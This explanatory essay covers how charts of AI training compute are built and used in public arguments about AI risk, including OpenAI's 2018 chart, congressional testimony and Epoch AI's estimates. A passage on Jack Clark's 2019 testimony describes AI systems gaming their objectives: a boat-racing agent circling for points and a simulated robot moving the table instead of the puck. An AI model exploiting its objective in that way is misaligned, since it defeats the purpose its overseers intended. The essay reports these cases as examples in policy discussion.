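# Charts of AI training compute in public arguments about AI risk

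## What training compute is and what a chart of it can show

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. For the largest models, it has grown about a billionfold since 2012. Since 2018, people worried about where AI is heading have put charts of that growth into congressional testimony, newspaper essays, official reports and campaign material. Nearly all of these charts show time on the horizontal axis and compute on the vertical axis, with a dot for each model, and the dots rise from left to right. Authors usually use them to argue that AI is becoming dangerous or soon will be. How well a chart supports that conclusion depends on what the dots measure and on a lot of information that isn't on the chart.

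### Totals and speeds

A modern AI model is, roughly, a very long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run examples through the formula, measure how wrong the answers are and adjust the parameters slightly, many times over. Nearly all of this work is addition and multiplication. Each addition or multiplication counts as one FLOP, short for floating-point operation (floating point is a format computers use for numbers with a fractional part). Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, pictures a room full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals button is one FLOP.

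Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations used to train a model. The speed of a machine is the number of operations it performs per second, measured in FLOP/s. A slow machine that runs for a year can perform the same total as a fast one that runs for a week.

The mathematician Higham (2023) notes that "flops" is used both as a plural, for several floating-point operations, and for operations per second. Public writing about AI mixes the two meanings. In the Financial Times essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), the investor Ian Hogarth defined FLOPS as floating-point operations per second, a measure of a supercomputer's power, and then gave the compute behind the largest model of 2022 as "1e+24 FLOPS", meaning 10^24, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. That number only makes sense as a total, because as a speed it would be a million times that of the fastest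 supercomputer, going by the figure of about 10^18 FLOP/s in the comments under the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*. Suleyman writes of training totals of 10^26 FLOPs and later explains that one teraFLOP is a trillion calculations per second.

The forum post recommends writing FLOP for totals and FLOP/s for speeds. That helps, but one commenter, a researcher who compiles training-compute figures, reported that readers often mistook them for a measure of performance and suspected that the abbreviation was only part of the reason. Readers who think the chart shows computer speed will attribute the growth to faster machines. Chips have become faster, but according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, developers have also run more chips in parallel and trained for longer. Much of the growth in the chart therefore reflects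 increased spending.

Training compute, as defined for Our World in Data's interactive chart *Notable AI models*, includes the main training run and any later fine-tuning of the same model, but not the computing needed when people use the model. A chart of training compute therefore shows only part of the computing that AI uses, and a company could double its data centers without changing any point on the chart.

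### Working out one dot

AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network from the University of Toronto, often appears near the start of these charts. It is a good example because OpenAI calculated the network's training compute in two ways in an appendix to *AI and compute* (2018).

One way is to count the operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) to process one image. Each multiply-add counts as two FLOP. That is a convention, and not an eternal one: Higham traces it to 1989, before which the pair counted as a single flop. Next comes a factor of three. Processing the image is the "forward pass", and after it the computer makes a "backward pass" to work out how to adjust the parameters. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the backward pass involves two calculations for each layer of the network,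 each about as costly as the forward pass, so that one full round costs three times the forward pass alone. AlexNet's makers had 1.2 million images and went through the set 90 times:

0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI gives the result as 470 petaFLOP, or 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP). The printed inputs give 486 petaFLOP, and the difference is presumably due to rounding.

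The other way ignores the network and looks at the hardware. AlexNet's makers reported that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics chips (GPUs). OpenAI took each chip's top speed as 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s and the time as 5.5 days, which is 475,200 seconds. Chips in real use fall well short of their top speed, since they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so OpenAI assumed that they did useful work at 33% of it:

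2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The hardware-time estimate for AlexNet is 500 petaFLOP. The appendix's calculation is hard to check because it uses "PF" for a speed on one line and for a total on the next, and leaves out the number of seconds. OpenAI's chart uses a third unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, or roughly 10^20 FLOP. Like the kilowatt-hour, it multiplies a rate by a time. AlexNet comes to 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 0.0058 by hardware time.

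The two methods share almost no inputs, but their estimates are about 6% apart, at roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The appendix gives both calculations for five systems, and the widest gap, for a Google project called Neural Architecture Search, is between 1.9 million and 2.8 million petaFLOP. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. An error of that size barely moves a point on a chart whose top and bottom differ by a factor of a billion, so the trend is still visible. Both methods depend on developers disclosing either the design of the model or the hardware and the training time. When they disclose neither, the estimate is much closer to a guess.

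### What the axis does

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Two OOMs are a factor of 100, and nine are a factor of a billion. Epoch AI's table of notable models lists several hundred from 2010 to 2025. Training took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet and 5.0 × 10^26 for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. These figures are nine OOMs apart, too wide a range to read on an ordinary linear axis.

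Suppose the models are plotted on a poster one metre tall. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts of compute, with zero at the bottom edge and Grok 4 at the top. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples. The bottom edge is 10^17 FLOP and the top edge is 10^27, so every 10 centimetres upward means ten times as much compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Height, linear axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
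|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10^17 | 0.000001 mm | 7 cm |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.9 × 10^21 | 0.004 mm | 43 cm |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.6 mm | 65 cm |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4 cm | 83 cm |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 2.1 × 10^26 | 42 cm | 93 cm |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 100 cm | 97 cm |

On the linear poster, every model from before 2023 lies within 6 millimetres of the bottom edge. Only Grok 4, its predecessor Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are more than 11 centimetres above it. Training compute appears to stay flat for over a decade and then rise suddenly.

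That impression is mostly an artefact of the linear axis. Cutting the same table off at the end of 2020 and rescaling the poster so that GPT-3 sits at the top puts every model from before September 2019 in the bottom 3 centimetres, and the explosion then seems to begin in late 2019. The same happens with any quantity that multiplies by a steady factor. At five times a year, a value from two years ago is 4% of the current one, so the sharp bend always appears just before the present. The bend is therefore not evidence that the pace of AI development has recently changed.

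On a logarithmic axis, steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a change of pace shows up as a change of slope. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that the straight line also makes exponential growth look less dramatic than it is. Forethought's main concern is a different kind of chart, which plots a model's test score against compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. A straight line on that chart makes the returns to compute look better than they are, because each equal gain in score takes several times more compute than the one before. The two kinds of chart are easy to confuse, but they bear on different claims. A chart with time on the horizontal axis shows how fast developers are scaling up compute, while one with compute on that axis shows how much scores improve as compute grows.

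The slope of a line on a chart means little by itself, since stretching the chart vertically makes any rising line steeper. What matters is the growth rate. Epoch AI's dashboard lets visitors switch between three equivalent ways of stating it for the training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time: 5× a year, 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.699, which gives the 0.7 OOMs. A doubling is 0.301 OOMs, and 0.301 divided by 0.699 is 0.43 of a year, or 5.2 months. "0.7 OOMs" sounds small unless the reader remembers that adding OOMs means multiplying compute. Five years at that rate add 3.5 OOMs, which is a factor of about 3,000.

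### The argument around the chart

A chart of training compute is an input chart. It tracks what goes into AI development, as opposed to what models can do or what harm they cause. OpenAI was open about this in 2018. It named algorithms and data as the other main inputs and gave a practical reason for plotting compute, which was that the other two are hard to track. To get from this one input to a warning about AI, an author needs four separate claims:

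1. Training compute has grown.
2. It will go on growing.
3. More training compute produces more capable models (the capability step).
4. More capable models are more dangerous, by some stated route (the risk step).

If the estimates are sound, the chart is strong evidence that compute has grown, but it does not establish any of the other claims in the argument.

More than any other claim, the chart encourages readers to accept without argument that growth will continue, because a straight line is easy to extend. A trend that has held for a long time is some reason to expect more of it, but this one depends on companies continuing to buy more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year, which over five years would multiply the cost of a single run by about 500. Whether companies can and will pay that depends on money, chips and electricity. OpenAI acknowledged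 that past trends cannot settle how long this one will last, or what will happen while it does.

People have doubted the capability step since the charts first appeared. When Synced (2018), an AI news site, collected reactions to OpenAI's analysis, Will Knight of MIT Technology Review doubted that capabilities would always advance with computing power, since that assumes data and hardware are all one needs. The step now has much better support, including the fitted formulas known as scaling laws, but that support comes from research on how models perform, not from the compute curve. A compute chart can also obscure a model's importance. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design that gives GPT its T and one of the most consequential models of the decade. Epoch AI lists it at 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about one nine-hundredth of the compute behind Google's translation system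 of the year before, so it appears well below the trend.

The chart doesn't help with the remaining step, from capability to risk. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) suggests one way that bigger models could become dangerous. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow, so harmful behaviors might too, which would make them harder to anticipate. (A note in the article adds that some researchers attribute the abruptness to how tests are scored.) Many readers will assume their own link between capability and risk without noticing. But the curve is equally compatible with other outcomes. Hogarth took it as a reason to fear that AI could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race", while Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now works at Microsoft, expects AI to bring "cognitive abundance". Both believe that compute has grown enormously and that capability follows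 compute, so the chart can't settle their disagreement about where AI will lead.

Readers can test OpenAI's 2018 chart, and every public use of such charts since, by asking which of the same four claims the author states and which the author gives a reason to believe.

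## OpenAI's 2018 compute chart and its use before the US Congress

On 16 May 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, published *AI and compute*. The post's chart showed training compute rising about 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Six weeks later OpenAI's chief technology officer quoted that figure to two subcommittees of the House of Representatives while arguing that human-level AI might arrive sooner than most people expected.

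### What OpenAI plotted

The chart has fifteen dots. OpenAI picked results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough detail to estimate the amount. The chart therefore shows the experiments that used the most compute, and is little guide to how much an ordinary AI project used in 2017.

On the chart's line of best fit, compute doubles every 3.43 months. OpenAI first rounded this to 3.5 and later to 3.4, so both figures circulate. OpenAI also changed its comparison with Moore's law, the rule of thumb for how fast computer chips improve. The original text, which the forecasting project AI Impacts copied, used a doubling time of 18 months, which would have produced only a 12-fold rise over the same period. The revised text uses two years, which gives a 7-fold rise.

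The 300,000-fold increase depends a good deal on the chart's last point. Multiplying AlexNet's 0.0058 petaflop/s-days by 300,000 gives about 1,740 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, for the top of the chart. Among the systems for which OpenAI published its calculations, the largest is Google's 2016 translation system, at 79 petaflop/s-days. A chart that stopped there would have shown a rise of about 14,000-fold over roughly four years. That is still a doubling every three and a half months, so leaving out the Go programs greatly reduces the total increase but not the growth rate.

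OpenAI also split the period into eras, which explain the growth better than the line does. Before 2012, researchers rarely trained on GPUs. From 2012 to 2014, most used one to eight. From 2014 to 2016, large results took 10 to 100 GPUs, each about five times as fast as the earlier chips, and adding more brought little benefit. In 2016 and 2017, new training methods and specialised chips made larger numbers useful, at least for some applications. The smooth line therefore reflects a few separate jumps in how many chips researchers could use at once and were willing to pay for, and extending it would take more such jumps.

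In November 2019 OpenAI added older systems to its chart, as Hao reported in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times* (2019), an article for MIT Technology Review. The earliest was the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. From then until 2012, training compute doubled about every two years. The "seven times" in the headline is the ratio of that 24-month doubling time to the 3.4-month doubling time after 2012. OpenAI aimed only to get the older estimates within the right order of magnitude, since many of the old papers left out details of the computers used.

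### What OpenAI concluded from it

OpenAI addressed the link between compute and capability in one sentence, writing that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance within many current domains. It added that massive compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms, and an appendix listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 method for producing synthetic images, which OpenAI estimated had used less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days, about the same as AlexNet.

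OpenAI leaned towards thinking that growth would continue. The largest training runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, and many startups were designing chips for AI. But cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit their efficiency. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend wouldn't continue in the short term, which is much weaker than forecasting that it would.

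The conclusion about safety was similarly cautious. OpenAI argued that even a reasonable potential for rapid gains in capability made it critical to start work on safety and malicious use immediately. This argument is about lead time and doesn't explain how a more capable system would come to do harm, so the post gives readers who don't already think advanced AI is dangerous no reason to think so. The 2019 addendum drew a quite different policy lesson from the same growth. It said governments should consider giving academic researchers more money, because some kinds of AI research were becoming too expensive for them.

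### The hearing of 26 June 2018

According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2018), the subcommittees on Research and Technology and on Energy met to learn about the state of AI and the difference between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as recognising faces, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) would handle most of what people can do. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

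The official transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), records two people describing AGI as far off before OpenAI's Greg Brockman spoke. The chairwoman, Barbara Comstock, called it decades away in her opening remarks. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and advises for Congress, then testified that general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all".

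Brockman told the members that AI rests on data, computing power and algorithms. He told them the chart's figures for computing power, which had doubled every three and a half months since 2012 and increased 300,000 times in total. OpenAI expected this growth to continue for five more years on proven hardware, without any breakthrough such as quantum computing. He then asked them to imagine a phone battery whose life grew from one day to 800 years, and then to 100 million years five years later. He had used the 800-year part of the comparison the day before, in VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018).

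The sums behind the battery are right. 300,000 days is 821 years. Five years is 60 months, or about 17.1 doublings at 3.5 months each:

2^(60/3.5) ≈ 145,000

and 821 years times 145,000 is 119 million years. A smaller slip is in Brockman's written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, which has compute doubling every 3.5 months "for the past six years". Six full years at that rate would give a 1.6-million-fold rise. The 300,000 fits a period of about five years and four months.

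The battery analogy is flawed because it compares training compute, a resource that developers use, to battery life, a benefit that phone owners get. Nobody at OpenAI thought that AlphaGo Zero was 300,000 times as good as AlexNet at anything. A phone that used 300,000 times as much electricity would have been a closer comparison, but it would have sounded much less like progress.

Brockman had separate evidence for the step from compute to capability. His written testimony lists image recognition rising from 75% accuracy in 2011 to about 98% in 2017, on a test where people score around 95%, and game-playing systems moving from Atari to Go to the strategy game Dota. It also gives a causal explanation. Neural networks in their modern form date from the 1980s, when computers could run only tiny ones, and they became the dominant method for image recognition in 2012, once computers were fast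 enough. This is decent evidence that a lack of compute had been holding the field back, but it doesn't show how much further the field could advance through more compute alone.

Brockman said it was an open question whether the coming "tsunami of compute", together with better algorithms, would be enough for AGI, and that OpenAI "can't confidently rule it out". He also warned in writing against too much confidence in either direction.

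He then turned to the dangers, which he didn't derive from the chart. He said the core danger of AGI was rapid change, which might come through machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified badly, through people subverting AI systems, or through an economy that grew for its own sake and no longer improved human lives. The written testimony adds a military arms race, which would press countries to deploy systems before checking that they were safe. All of these would be worries even if compute had grown only tenfold since 2012, but the actual growth figure makes them more urgent, since there is less time to deal with them if AGI could come soon. His main request was correspondingly mild. He wanted the government to start measuring progress in AI.

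### How the members took it

Daniel Lipinski of Illinois asked Brockman why he and the GAO saw AGI so differently. Brockman again pointed to compute, citing growth of "about ten orders of magnitude" over the decade, which is the past 300,000-fold rise multiplied by the expected 145,000-fold rise. He compared the 300,000-fold rise with the 12-fold growth of Moore's law. He said this didn't mean that AGI would happen soon, only that nobody could rule it out.

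Persons accepted that computing power was growing exponentially but had doubts about what would follow. He said many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how fast general AI would come, because human intelligence is hard to imitate and nobody has properly defined it. IPWatchdog, a patent-law site that covered the hearing, described this as pushing back slightly, but Persons was objecting to the step on which the argument depended. Nobody pursued the objection. Lipinski was short of time, so he cut Persons off and asked about jobs.

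Two other members brought up the growth in computing power. Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut said that the advances Brockman described made Moore's law "look puny", then asked about diversity among AI developers and whether the field needed ethics centres like those in medicine. Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, had used neural networks to classify particle collisions in the 1990s. He said that the algorithms had not changed much since then, but that the difference in computing power was breathtaking and there would be a huge leap forward even without brilliant new ideas. Foster stated the capability step more clearly than any other member. He applied it to the workplace and to Congress's shortage of technical staff, and separately urged colleagues to read a report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI had co-written.

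Most of the other questions had little to do with the curve. Randy Weber of Texas asked how to train people for new jobs when the field was moving so fast. He also asked the witnesses to answer yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in a really bad spot, and all three said yes. Dana Rohrabacher of California worried about lower-skilled workers losing their jobs. Debbie Lesko of Arizona asked which countries led and how to guard against espionage.

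Marc Veasey of Texas asked about the doomsday scenarios. Brockman answered that thinking about AGI in 2018 was like thinking about the internet in the late 1950s, except that AGI might develop much faster. He listed malicious actors, unsafe design and disputes over who owns the technology and what values it has, but didn't mention compute. The third witness, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, later said that her doomsday scenario was waking up in 20 years to find the field still lacking diversity. Members sent Brockman written questions afterwards, including one on AGI in cyberattacks and one on preventing "psychopath" AIs, according to the printed record of the U.S. House of Representatives.

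Brockman also brought up compute when answering questions. He cited the 300,000-fold study as an example of the measurement that government should support. When Paul Tonko of New York asked how to help universities, Brockman pointed out that OpenAI's recent Dota result had needed about 10,000 machines, which an academic lab had no obvious way to get. The 300,000-fold figure clearly impressed the members who mentioned it, but little in the record suggests that it moved any of them towards Brockman's view of AGI, or away from the concerns about jobs and competition that they had brought with them.

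### Jack Clark's testimony before and after the chart

OpenAI testified to Congress that spring, a month before it published the chart. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018), the lab's strategy and communications director, gave no figure for compute growth. He measured progress by an output, the accuracy of image recognition, which had risen from about 85% to 98% in five years. He also described harms that already existed or were close, such as fake pornographic videos of celebrities and synthetic propaganda, and attributed the advance in fake images to new techniques from 2014. He very likely meant GANs, which are on OpenAI's list of results that took little compute. If so, the basic method behind the most concrete danger in his testimony came from an experiment that would have been near the bottom of the chart.

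A year later, in June 2019, Clark did use the number. He told the House science committee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019) that compute had risen 300,000-fold in six years, and drew two implications. AI might progress faster than people intuitively expect, because they are bad at picturing so large an increase. The technical weaknesses of AI systems would also "scale up" with the compute used, unless developers found smarter algorithms and society found better ways to govern the developers. Failures that are minor in a small system could then do more harm in a large one.

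This claim connects compute to risk, which neither OpenAI's post nor Brockman's testimony does. Clark supported it with examples. An OpenAI system playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon collecting points, while on fire, and didn't finish the race. A simulated robot that was supposed to slide a hockey puck across a table moved the table instead. These examples show that AI systems can follow an instruction literally and miss its purpose, but not that the problem gets worse with more compute, which the claim requires. Some weaknesses might well shrink as models improve.

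He didn't take that step in his spoken statement. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he cited the 300,000-fold rise as a sign of how much industry was investing, then discussed image classifiers that fail on products from poor countries and face recognition that fails on darker skin. He attributed these failures mainly to poor training data and badly chosen objectives.

### Five years later

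Critics challenged the forecast within months. *On AI and Compute*, an essay of the time, relays the researcher Ryan Carey's argument that compute per training run was doubling every 3.5 months, while the compute that a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly. Rising budgets accounted for most of the gap, and they could not keep rising indefinitely. In December 2018 Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, discussed Brockman's use of the trend and argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If the progress since 2012 had required 300,000 times more compute, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than people thought, and progress should slow when spending does.

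Brockman's five-year period ended in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for GPT-4 and two other models with the highest value on the 2018 chart, and expresses each in terms of Brockman's phone battery analogy.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 2018 top | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the 2018 chart | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1 | 800 years |
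| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2 | 1,700 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 140 | 115,000 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3,300 | 2.7 million years |
| Brockman's forecast for mid-2023 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 145,000 | 119 million years |

GPT-4 used about a thousandth of the forecast compute. Training compute had risen 140-fold in five years, doubling roughly every eight and a half months. Even Grok 4, two years after the deadline, used only about a fortieth of the forecast amount. The slowdown began almost as soon as OpenAI published the chart. GPT-3, two years later, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend implied seven doublings.

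The written testimony was more accurate. It says that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but the only claim it ties to five years is that the technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year". A 140-fold rise is substantial. The comparison to a 100-million-year battery made a stronger claim, and its number was wrong. The slower rise doesn't settle whether Brockman or Persons was right about AGI, because they disagreed about how much compute could achieve.

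### The prediction that the trend would break

In January 2022, before the five years were up, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) explained why the trend could not continue. Their paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reuses OpenAI's title, *AI and Compute*. They assumed that training compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months and calculated what each future model would cost.

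At the prices Google then charged for its AI chips, one petaflop/s-day cost about $450. GPT-3, at some 3,600 petaflop/s-days, would have cost around $1.65 million, though Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million more realistic. On the chart's trend line, a model at the end of 2021 would need just over a million petaflop/s-days, at more than $450 million. In May 2023 a single model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion), and in June 2026 as much as the US economy produces in a year. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, faster than it had been, the June 2026 date would move only to May 2027.

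The supply of chips was another limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 training one model would require every chip in the world's data centres to run for three years. Even if the supply were ten times their estimate, the trend would reach that point only one year later. It would also be hard to get so many chips to work together. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and each copy of a recent model from Nvidia and Microsoft was spread over 280. The chips have to keep passing results to each other, and at some point this communication slows the training.

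They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and perhaps already had, since GPT-3 was well below the 20,000 petaflop/s-days that their line gave for its release date. The trend did break. Their line gives about 20 million petaflop/s-days when extended to March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, but GPT-4 took only about 240,000. GPT-4 fell short even though their line is lower, and so easier to match, than one drawn from the top of OpenAI's chart. They also correctly expected growth to slow rather than stop abruptly.

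Their forecast has done much worse. They expected that as compute became harder to get, researchers would shift partly from using more of it towards better algorithms and models built for particular applications. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which had needed only a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips. They advised policymakers to put talent ahead of outspending rivals on computing power. They also reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips than they already had, but Grok 4 later took about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute.

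Developers have kept buying more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites OpenAI's disclosures that its stock of computing power has been tripling every year, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the annual growth in spending on compute at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. These figures rule out a general retreat from compute, though they aren't growth rates for single training runs. Lohn and Musser had shown that growth at one particular exponential rate was unaffordable, but slower exponential growth has stayed affordable for much longer than they expected.

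## The Epoch AI and Our World in Data charts and the estimates behind them

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) appeared in February 2022, a month after Lohn and Musser argued that OpenAI's trend would have to break. It covered 123 models, about eight times as many as OpenAI had plotted, and found much slower growth. The study's spreadsheet grew into Epoch AI's database, which now tracks over 3,700 models, and Our World in Data turns that database into an interactive chart. Both organisations let anyone copy their charts for free, and this has become the most reused compute chart.

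### Three eras

Sevilla and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute. The table gives their main results, with the doubling times also shown as growth per year.

| Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
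| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

Training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law until 2010, then faster. In late 2015 a separate group of large-scale models appeared, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, that used about a hundred times more compute than the others. This group is the weakest part of the analysis. The researchers acknowledged that they picked its members by eye and then chose a statistical cut-off that would select the same ones. Other cut-offs gave similar doubling times, but the group has only 16 models, which is a small number for fitting a trend, and the researchers weren't confident that the two groups were distinct.

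When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years on OpenAI's chart, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 models, close to OpenAI's 3.4, so OpenAI hadn't miscounted. Growth may have slowed after 2017. Or OpenAI may have drawn one line through two kinds of projects, ordinary experiments in the early years and a few flagship projects with far bigger budgets at the end, which would make the line steeper than the long-run trend of either kind. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation, partly because the single line didn't extend past 2017. Under either explanation, the pace that Brockman described to Congress applied only to one short period.

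### Which models get a dot

The chart shows models that researchers judged notable. In 2022, a model counted as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, made an important advance on the state of the art, or was used in a notable setting. Models from 2020 onward hadn't had time to collect citations, so the researchers relied on their own judgement for those.

The rules have since changed. According to *Inclusion*, a page of Epoch AI's database documentation, a model now qualifies if it has over 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance or historical significance. It also qualifies if its training cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Staff can add other models that they consider equally notable.

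The cost rule selects models by almost the same quantity the chart plots. Its threshold rises with the record, so a new model included only for its cost will usually be within about two orders of magnitude of the top. Where a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI also prefers the version that used the most compute. The recent dots are therefore higher than they would be for AI research as a whole. That doesn't necessarily make the trend too steep. Sevilla and colleagues expected that adding more obscure models that used less compute would lower the recent part of the line but shorten the doubling time, because the largest models had been growing more slowly than the rest. The selection rules hardly affect growth rates for frontier models, because those rates are calculated from only the few largest models of each period.

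The database covers few models from the early decades. In June 2026 it held 215 from before 2010, mostly ones that textbooks and reviews mention, and 3,306 from 2010 onward.

### Five ways to get a number

The best source is the developer. If a company publishes its training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure into the database. Otherwise, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, staff prefer to count operations, as OpenAI did for AlexNet. For most language models the count reduces to a short formula: 6 × parameters × tokens. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model trains on, and the six combines the factors of two and three from the AlexNet calculation. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

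6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The third method, working from the hardware and the training time, needs more assumptions. OpenAI disclosed that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed a number format in which the chip's top speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and assumed the chip ran at 30% of that speed, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The developers of MedBERT, a medical model, trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't state the number format, which alone could change the estimate fourfold.

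Researchers can also estimate compute from the cost of training. For Mistral Large, a French model, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by a cloud company's rental price for chips and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. When developers disclose almost nothing, the last resort is to infer compute from the model's test scores.

Epoch AI labels each compute estimate by its 90% interval, which is within a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. At a growth rate of five times a year, compute takes about eight months to grow by a factor of 3, 17 months by a factor of 10 and over two years by a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. It is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with an interval from 7 × 10^23, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5 × 10^26, more than Grok 4's. Epoch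 AI's own graph marks points like this with a small question mark.

Errors of this size have little effect on the long-run trend, because the models on the chart span many orders of magnitude and the errors partly cancel out. They matter much more over short periods. Epoch AI estimated that the compute of notable models grew 4.4× a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. At the low end, growth would have been much slower than in the decade before.

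### Compute inferred from test scores

To infer a model's training compute from its scores, Epoch AI starts with other models whose compute it knows. For each benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. Epoch AI checked the method by withholding models' known compute and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, though the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

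Using these dots to explain why models have become more capable is circular. Epoch AI placed them high on the chart because the models scored well, so they can't be evidence that the models scored well because they used a lot of compute. Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude such estimates from any analysis of benchmarks and compute. The database has a field for filtering them out, but someone who pastes an image of the chart into an essay can't use it.

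The method can also distort the growth rate. If a company uses a better algorithm to get a higher score from the same compute, the compute estimate will be too high. Epoch AI reduced the problem by comparing new models only with others at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the comparison models and so had probably benefited from better algorithms. It also ruled the method out for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute while answering.

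These figures are unsettled. For example, Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models gives GPT-4.5's training compute as 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, inferred from benchmarks, while the table of notable models gives 2.1 × 10^26, more than three times as much.

### What counts as the frontier

The estimated growth rate of training compute for the largest models has changed with how those models are defined. In 2022 they were defined as statistical outliers. In 2024, with three times as many estimates, Epoch AI defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. The headline figure on its November 2026 dashboard uses the top five language models.

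| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) |
| Top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Top ten, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Top ten, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4 to 12.2) |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) |
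| Top five language models | Since 2020 | 5× (4 to 6) |

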